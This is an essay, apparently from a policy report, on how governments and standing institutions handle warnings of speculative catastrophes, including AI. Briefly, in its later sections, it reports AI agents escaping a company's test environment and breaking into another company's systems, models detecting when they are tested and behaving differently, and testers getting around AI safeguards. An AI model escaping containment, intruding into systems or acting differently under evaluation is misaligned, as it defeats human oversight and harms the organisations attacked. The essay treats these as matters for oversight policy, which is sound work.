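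The speed of progress is another source of disagreement. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to later work by Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, with results that would overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about what AI can't do. People can at least watch for this. Two officials who will never agree on the chance of extinction may be able to agree on which developments they would expect to see first.

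For many decisions, officials don't need a precise probability. Suppose a £100 million safety programme would remove 1 percent of the risk that AI kills all 69 million people in the UK this century, and the government values each life at £2 million. The loss would be £138 trillion, and the programme breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 14,000:

1/13,800 × 0.01 × £138 trillion = £100 million

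The median superforecaster's estimate is about 50 times higher than that, and the median expert's about 400 times higher. An official who wanted to reject the programme would have to explain why both groups were wrong by so much, or why the programme wouldn't work. The second explanation would often be stronger, because nobody knows how to measure whether a programme removes 1 percent of the risk or none of it. When the potential loss is huge, almost any claimed effect makes the programme seem worth the money.

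Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also much stronger against measures that place a heavy burden on people than against those that don't. Banning companies from releasing AI models for anyone to use and modify would heavily burden some people to reduce a risk that others have only estimated, and those people are entitled to a better justification than a median forecast. A government that only wants to fund research or write an emergency plan owes the public much less justification.

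### Judging a lone warner

Panels and tournaments produce collective judgements, but some important warnings come from one person whom the group has ignored. In *Warnings* (2017), the former national security officials Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy tried to work out how to recognise such people, whom they call Cassandras after the prophetess in Greek myth whose true predictions nobody believed. Clarke had warned the White House about al-Qaeda before the September 11 attacks.

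One of Clarke and Eddy's cases is Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who told the US Securities and Exchange Commission several times from 2000 onwards that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud. The commission failed to stop Madoff, who confessed in December 2008. Clarke and Eddy used this and other disasters to draw up a checklist of about two dozen features under four headings.

The first heading covers the warning itself, which officials tend to reject if the danger has never happened before, sounds outlandish or is too big to take in. The second covers the people who receive the warning, who may not understand the subject or may each assume it is somebody else's job. The third covers the person who gives it. Clarke and Eddy look for a proven expert who relies on data, questions accepted views and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. Cassandras are often anxious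 and can be hard to like. The last heading covers the critics, who may have money or a reputation at stake, may lack relevant expertise, or may say that now is not the time.

Much of this list also describes cranks, who say outlandish things, question accepted views, feel a duty to warn people and get ignored by officials. The features under the first two headings explain why someone might wrongly ignore a true warning, but they are just as common when the warning is false. Only the warner's expertise and data make a warning much more credible, though weak arguments from critics make it slightly more so.

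People with those features can still be wrong. Ehrlich would have scored well in 1968, because he was a scientist who cited figures on population and food, felt strongly that he had to speak out and had critics with businesses to protect. Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst, appears in the book because she warned about Citigroup in 2007, before the financial crisis. In 2010 she predicted 50 to 100 or more large defaults by American cities, counties and towns in the following year, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but nothing on that scale happened.

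Clarke and Eddy built their list mainly from people who had turned out to be right, so they couldn't learn how often people who were wrong had the same features. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 warnings are true, and that the checklist passes 8 of those and a tenth of the 990 false ones. It would pass 107 warnings, of which about 7 percent would be true. The checklist would still be valuable, because an official could examine 107 warnings more carefully than 1,000. But with so few true warnings among those that passed, a high score would justify only further investigation.

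The most useful question an official can ask about a warning is probably which of its claims anyone could check now. Markopolos pointed out that Madoff's supposed strategy would have needed more stock options than existed on the exchange, which an investigator could have confirmed with a few phone calls. Frisch and Peierls gave other physicists a calculation to check. But Ehrlich's main claim could only be tested by waiting to see whether the famines he predicted came. People who warn about a technology that nobody has built may also have to wait for evidence, and an official can then ask them to name the first result that would prove them wrong.

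## Which standing institutions keep attention on speculative risks

It can take ten years to find out whether a warning about an unbuilt technology was right, and few ministers or officials stay in one job that long. Somebody has to remember which result would prove the warning wrong, look for it, and explain the finding to a minister who has never heard of the subject. Several governments have set up permanent bodies that could do this. How much they can achieve depends on their money and staff, who sets their agenda, who has to answer them, and who can abolish them.

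### Congress's own technology experts

In the 1960s members of Congress relied largely on the president's experts to tell them whether a new technology was promising or dangerous. In a 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

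Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to provide early indications of a technology's likely benefits and harms. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on its board. Committee chairs and the board could order a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. OTA's analysts set out options without recommending any, and nobody had to respond to their reports.

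This kept OTA close to legislators but made it poor at spotting dangers early, because a danger that interested no committee had no obvious sponsor. Its second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priorities, ranging from uses of technology in space to its effects on jobs and inflation. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* calls this approach truer to the original idea of early warning, but it conflicted with OTA's other job of helping committees with their immediate business.

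The law that OTA most clearly influenced was about lie detectors. In 1983 its analysts reviewed the research and found little evidence that the machines worked for screening employees. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them that way. Trade unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned for the ban, but the review gave legislators a scientific reason for it.

OTA studied technologies already in use, such as lie detectors, but it also examined dangers that had never happened. In 1993, four years before Richard Preston published his novel about a biological attack, it estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores released over Washington on a calm, clear night could kill between one and three million people.

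OTA's best-known dispute was over Ronald Reagan's missile shield, which people already called science fiction. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary, wrote a paper for OTA concluding that a near-perfect shield was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of OTA's staff of trying to discredit the programme, and Senator Jesse Helms called their work on it "pernicious and distorted". The United States never built the shield Reagan described, so Carter was probably right, but his paper helped convince many Republicans that OTA was biased.

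Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) received $21.3 million for 1995, and its critics argued that other agencies could do the same work. Ron Packard, who managed the bill that ended its funding, called its staff "good, solid professionals" but said they could do their jobs elsewhere. Critics also complained that studies could take 18 months or more and often arrived after Congress had decided. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay from the time, noted that OTA's critics were raising concerns very similar to those raised before it existed.

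The complaint about late reports was fair, but the claim that OTA duplicated other agencies' work looks weaker in hindsight. OTA had produced about 750 assessments, papers and other documents. GAO, the congressional audit office, took over some of the work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. The totals aren't directly comparable because OTA's includes many short papers, but other agencies clearly didn't replace its work quickly. GAO opened a larger science office in 2019 and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

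Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so a later Congress could revive it just by funding it. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* reports that conservatives in particular still doubt whether OTA's model works and worry about its political baggage.

### Finland and Singapore

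Finland's Parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993, made up of 17 legislators from all parties. The government must publish a report on the country's long-term prospects at least once in each parliamentary term, and the committee's main task is to prepare Parliament's response, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*. The committee deals with the prime minister rather than a science minister, so it can raise subjects that cross departmental boundaries.

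The prime minister also chooses the report's theme. The Parliament of Finland (2011) defended this arrangement as suited to the country's political system, but it lets the government choose the question it will answer. The committee can commission its own studies, and it has been willing to look eccentric. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, it questioned an AI system as an expert witness.

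Finland's arrangement makes it hard for a ministry to avoid thinking about the future. According to the Finnish Government's *Government Report on the Future*, all the ministries worked together on scenarios for the first part of the latest report as part of their official duties. An official who raises a strange possibility is therefore doing assigned work, which should make ridicule less likely.

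The committee is harder to connect to a particular decision. It doesn't usually handle legislation (Parliament of Finland, 2018), so it has few opportunities to change a bill. This may also help it survive, because it rarely obstructs anyone. The political scientists Koskimaa and Raunio considered the Scotland Futures Forum, a think tank in the Scottish Parliament, its closest counterpart abroad.

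Singapore assigns foresight mostly to civil servants. The government started its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme in 2004, after the SARS outbreak and the discovery of a plot to bomb foreign embassies. Analysts in the government's national security secretariat used software to search large amounts of text for early signs of trouble. A separate Centre for Strategic Futures followed in 2009 and later moved into the prime minister's office, where its small staff develops scenarios and trains other officials.

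This gives the centre's staff unusually good access to decision-makers. But much of the work is confidential, and most accounts of its value come from officials who ran it or commissioned it. Singapore's faster response to Covid-19 than Britain's isn't good evidence for the scanning programme, because Singapore's officials could learn from their own memories of SARS, which had killed 33 people there. The same party has governed since 1959, so it's hard to tell whether the centre would survive a change of government.

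### Commissioners for future generations

Other countries have appointed one person to represent people who are not yet born. Wales created its Future Generations Commissioner by law in 2015. The commissioner can review how public bodies, including the Welsh government, take account of the long term and make recommendations to them. A body must follow these recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to reach the same goal, and it must publish its response.

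People most often connect the office with the 2019 decision by the first minister, Mark Drakeford, to cancel a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had publicly opposed the road. Drakeford said it cost too much and that he gave more weight to its environmental harm than the planning inspector who had supported it. Howe may have influenced him on the environmental harm, but the cost alone would have been enough to stop the road. The commissioner also works mostly on familiar subjects such as transport, housing and health, so the case is weak evidence of how the office would handle an unprecedented danger.

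Israel gave its commissioner more power. In 2001 the Knesset, its parliament, created a Commission for Future Generations under Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. Shoham could demand information from government bodies and give his opinion on bills. Committees had to allow him time to prepare it, which in practice let him slow legislation down. Some members came to resent an unelected official having that power, and they complained about the cost. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset didn't replace him, and it repealed the law in 2010.

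Hungary's parliament elected an environmental lawyer, Sándor Fülöp, as its commissioner for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints, take part in court cases and call on people to stop damaging the environment. Under the constitution that took effect in 2012, a single ombudsman's office absorbed his, and the advocate for future generations became a deputy with fewer staff and much less freedom to act. The government was reorganising several ombudsmen's offices at the time, so the change doesn't show that it was reacting to Fülöp's work.

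| Body | Who sets the agenda | Who must answer | Resources | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Committee chairs and its board | Nobody | $21.3 million in 1995, with up to 143 staff plus contractors | Congress, by withholding money |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Prime minister chooses the report's theme, committee chooses its own studies | Government must report, Parliament responds | 17 legislators and a small staff | Parliament |
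| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | Senior officials | Nobody outside government | Small unit in the prime minister's office | The government |
| Welsh commissioner | The commissioner, within the law | Public bodies, in writing | Roughly £1.5 million a year | Welsh Parliament |
| Israeli commissioner | The commissioner | Committees had to wait for his opinion | Small office | Knesset, by not replacing him |
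| Hungarian commissioner | The commissioner and public complaints | Authorities he wrote to | A few dozen staff | Parliament |

Israel's experience suggests that legislators will not tolerate a body that can delay them, but Congress also closed OTA, which couldn't delay anything. Six bodies are too few to show which design lasts longest, especially since countries with stable governments may keep all their institutions longer.

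Legal protection seems to matter less than one might expect. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *The Committee for the Future, Finnish Parliament researches long-term issues* (2014) describes the Finnish committee as having a constitutional basis, which probably helps. But Congress ended OTA without changing the law that created it, and the Knesset left Shoham's post empty for years before changing the statute. Support from more than one party may offer better protection. Asteroid detection had such support from Dana Rohrabacher and George Brown.

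### A law that asks about unlikely catastrophes

In the United States, which has no commissioner for future generations, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022 requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of risks that could seriously set back human civilisation worldwide. They must involve officials from across the government, including the Pentagon, NASA and the Treasury. The Act also covers existential risk, which it defines as human extinction alone, a narrower definition than most researchers use.

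The U.S. Code requires the report to Congress to include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years and a forecast of whether that risk will rise or fall in the next ten. The report must also list possible threats, "including even those that may have very low likelihood", whereas Britain's 2016 rule excluded the least likely events. The Act names emerging technologies as one source of danger, so an official doesn't have to persuade a superior that they belong on the list.

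The Act also requires the government's emergency plans to include a strategy for keeping civilians alive. Officials must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed at once, state governments can hardly function, and the military is too busy to help. FEMA's head must then lead an exercise within a year to test the strategy, and the secretary must report the results to Congress. But the Act gives the secretary no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports, according to the U.S. Code. An earlier bill in Congress would have created a separate interagency committee on catastrophic risk.

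The Department of Homeland Security asked researchers at RAND to assess six dangers: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. According to Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*, the department published the result at the end of October 2024, about ten months after the report to Congress was due.

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues concluded in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) that the overall risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing. They could quantify some dangers, estimating a yearly chance of about 1 in 15,000 for a supervolcano eruption and that an asteroid large enough to devastate the whole planet arrives about once every 10 million years.

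They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" because it depends on how people decide to build and use the technology. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. They thought AI could worsen other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, and that it could destabilise governments and economies or leave humans without control over their future. They listed pausing AI development until safety rules were in place as one way to reduce the risk.

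Willis and colleagues explained what they didn't know and why, which is not dismissal. They were equally frank about odd ideas, such as untested proposals to contain volcanic ash with tents in the stratosphere. But a busy official could easily read "deeply uncertain" as permission to wait. They recommended developing plans for risks when assessments have adequate evidence, which would leave AI until last. They partly guarded against this by also recommending research to reduce the uncertainty, and methods of planning for uncertainty that research can't remove.

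The assessment is weakest on what to do after an AI catastrophe. For asteroids, nuclear war and pandemics, Willis and colleagues listed ways to respond and recover. For AI they wrote that this was "not applicable" because nobody knew what form the disaster would take. But many precautions don't depend on the form. If an AI system disabled the power grid, people would need water, food and a way to communicate, just as they would after a solar storm. The Act's own emergency strategy follows this reasoning by planning for broken infrastructure, whatever the cause.

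The Act has had less effect since the assessment came out. Neither FEMA nor its parent department appears to have announced the emergency strategy or the exercise. FEMA's own survival has also been in doubt. On the fourth day of his second term, Donald Trump called for the agency's dissolution in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). A council he appointed made its final recommendations in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service reports that both the council and a bill in Congress would give states more of the responsibility for emergencies. That might work for floods and storms, but a single state can't do much about a global catastrophe.

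Congress also asked for a new report only every ten years, which is reasonable for volcanoes but far too long for AI. The 2024 assessment came out before any AI agents had escaped from a company's test and broken into another company's systems, and the next one isn't due until December 2033.

### Turning speculation into evidence

When Willis and colleagues said there was little evidence about AI's dangers, Britain and the United States had already set up institutes to produce more. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, with £100 million of initial funding for the institute and the taskforce it grew out of. The United States put its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

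The testers break a frightening question into smaller ones they can answer. Nobody can directly measure whether an AI system might cripple a country's computers, but testers can count how many hacking problems it solves. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the British institute reported that AI models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks on average, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Its researchers also found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. A minister can act on such results without deciding whether AI might destroy humanity.

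These tests measure what a system can do, which is only part of the risk. A model that solves a hacking problem in a laboratory may fail against a real company's defences, or may do better with a criminal's help. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and may behave differently. So a good score on a safety test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though a test that finds a dangerous ability does show that the ability exists.

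Both institutes have survived a change in political mood by changing their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both still study threats such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and the British institute also studies whether people could lose control of AI. But neither began with its own statute or the power to compel companies to cooperate. A minister could close the British institute more easily than Congress closed OTA, and it belongs to the department that promotes AI's growth. The American centre is no more secure, since it answers to a president who in September 2026 called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

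WLRN reports that a Democratic and a Republican representative announced a bill in September that would ask NIST to develop ways to find and control AI agents. This would build on work the agency already does, and the summer's break-ins make the bill's purpose easy to understand.

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises existing research on what AI can do, what might go wrong and how well safeguards work, but doesn't recommend policies. Governments agreed to support it at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio leads the work. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advice from people nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026.

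The report is useful to an official mainly because it describes experts' disagreements, which is more informative than averaging their views. According to the first edition, some experts considered it implausible that people could lose control of AI, others thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Bengio and his colleagues also described an "evidence dilemma", a form of the choice between false alarms and misses: a government that acts early may choose the wrong measure, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may act too late.

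No government has to reply to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the United States reportedly declined to endorse the 2026 edition. The United Nations created a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025. It may have more legitimacy with countries that were not at the Bletchley summit, but it will probably find it harder to stay out of diplomatic disputes.

### Replies, owners, red teams and triggers

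Most reform proposals try to ensure that warnings reach someone who must act on them or explain why not. The simplest would require ministers to reply publicly to warnings from a recognised body, as Welsh public bodies already must. No British minister had to say what would happen to the actions officials agreed on after Exercise Alice.

A minister could satisfy the rule with a paragraph of reassurance. That would be harder if the reply had to state roughly how likely the government thinks the danger is, what the cheapest useful precaution would cost, and what evidence would change its mind. Others could then check the reasoning, and a later minister could see whether the evidence had arrived.

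*Future Proof* (2021), from the British think tank now called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, also recommended naming a person responsible for each extreme risk, with a chief risk officer to check those people's work and an independent institute to check both. In the United States, the Frontier Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports.

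Making a named official responsible for a risk makes it harder for everyone to assume that it is somebody else's job. But that official may also work for a department that wants the technology to succeed, as the commerce secretary does. Moving the job to a separate agency would reduce this conflict of interest, but it would also take the official further from funding and from the people who understand the industry.

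Red teams are groups whose job is to attack a plan or an assumption. The Covid-19 inquiry recommended them for Britain, and Israel has had one, known as the devil's advocate unit, in its military intelligence service since the surprise attack of 1973. Israeli newspapers reported that the unit's head warned in the weeks before Hamas's October 2023 attack that Hamas might not be deterred. If the reports are right, the unit did its job but made no difference because no one had to act on its warnings. So a red team probably needs a minister or general who has to reply to it.

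The fourth proposal is to agree in advance what will trigger a response, as NASA did with its 1 percent rule for asteroids. "Imminent catastrophic risk" is a much vaguer standard, so officials would have to argue about what it meant during the emergency. Another American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make companies maintain ways to shut down their most advanced systems. These shutdown methods would be more useful if the government also decided beforehand when to use them.

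A trigger for AI could be an event that testers can recognise, such as a model escaping from a closed test environment. The first response could be small, such as a meeting within three days and a written decision within two weeks. This would not settle how dangerous the model was. A rule would also have to require monitoring, because OpenAI was reportedly slow to notice its own agent's escape. Companies might avoid tests that could set off a trigger, which is a reason to let an outside body run them.

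Experts don't agree on which legal measures would do the most good. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts in a Delphi study because the effectiveness of existing proposals was so uncertain. Their panel can help identify promising measures, but only experience or testing will show which ones work. Governments should therefore prefer measures they can reverse.

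Some American reformers want Congress to create a committee instead of an agency. In September 2026 House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI if they won the House in the midterms, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee of both chambers to address the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. Voters could remove its members, which answers the complaint Israeli legislators made about Shoham. But select committees usually last only as long as the Congress that creates them, and earlier working groups on AI produced little more than road maps. A permanent committee like Finland's would be a better model if Congress wanted to keep paying attention to the subject after the present alarm fades.

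### Objections to giving the worriers an office

One objection to some of these bodies is that they would give unelected experts influence over elected governments. The objection is strong if a body can block a law or close a company, but much weaker if it can only require an explanation, because a minister who publicly rejects its warning still makes the decision. Legislators can also control a body's agenda, as they did with the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but a body that waits for legislators to become interested can't give them much early warning.

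Enthusiasts may also take over the body. People who believe that a danger is urgent are the most likely to apply for jobs there, fund its research and attend its meetings. This already happens around the 2022 Act. Founders Pledge, whose members give to charity, granted $550,000 to launch an advocacy group called Global Shield. In September 2024 the group hosted members of Congress and people from FEMA and RAND at a meeting about carrying out the Act. This is ordinary lobbying, and companies do far more of it, but officials heard from people who already believed that catastrophic risks deserved more attention.

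RAND's cautious verdict on AI the following month suggests that lobbying had not determined the result. A body could protect itself further by appointing sceptics, limiting terms and publishing dissenting opinions. But it would also need people who understand the technology, and many of them have strong views or shares in AI companies, so no expert panel on AI could be entirely neutral.

Many official reports go unread. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser passed on complaints from colleagues that most studies by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) ended up "in the warehouse gathering dust". Another annual report on catastrophic risk could easily be ignored too. A two-page warning is more likely to be read if it is addressed to a named minister who has to answer it by a set date. OTA's analysts also gave briefings and testimony, which reached legislators faster than a full study could.

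The cost of a false alarm depends mostly on the response it triggers. If a written reply takes £10,000 of officials' time and a useful warning saves £100 million, the duty to reply pays for itself as long as at least 1 warning in 10,000 is useful. If suspending AI development costs £500 million and would entirely prevent a £10 billion disaster, it pays for itself only when the chance of that disaster is above 5 percent. A government can therefore afford to reply to almost any competent warning, but should ask for much better evidence before it stops an industry.

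False alarms also make ministers less likely to listen to the next warning. A unit that has raised 20 false alarms will find it hard to get a meeting, even if it gave each one only a 1 in 50 chance of being right. It could defend itself better if it had published every warning, including the false alarms, with a probability and a date for checking it. A minister could use that record to tell whether the unit had exaggerated or given honest odds. JPL already does something similar for asteroids.
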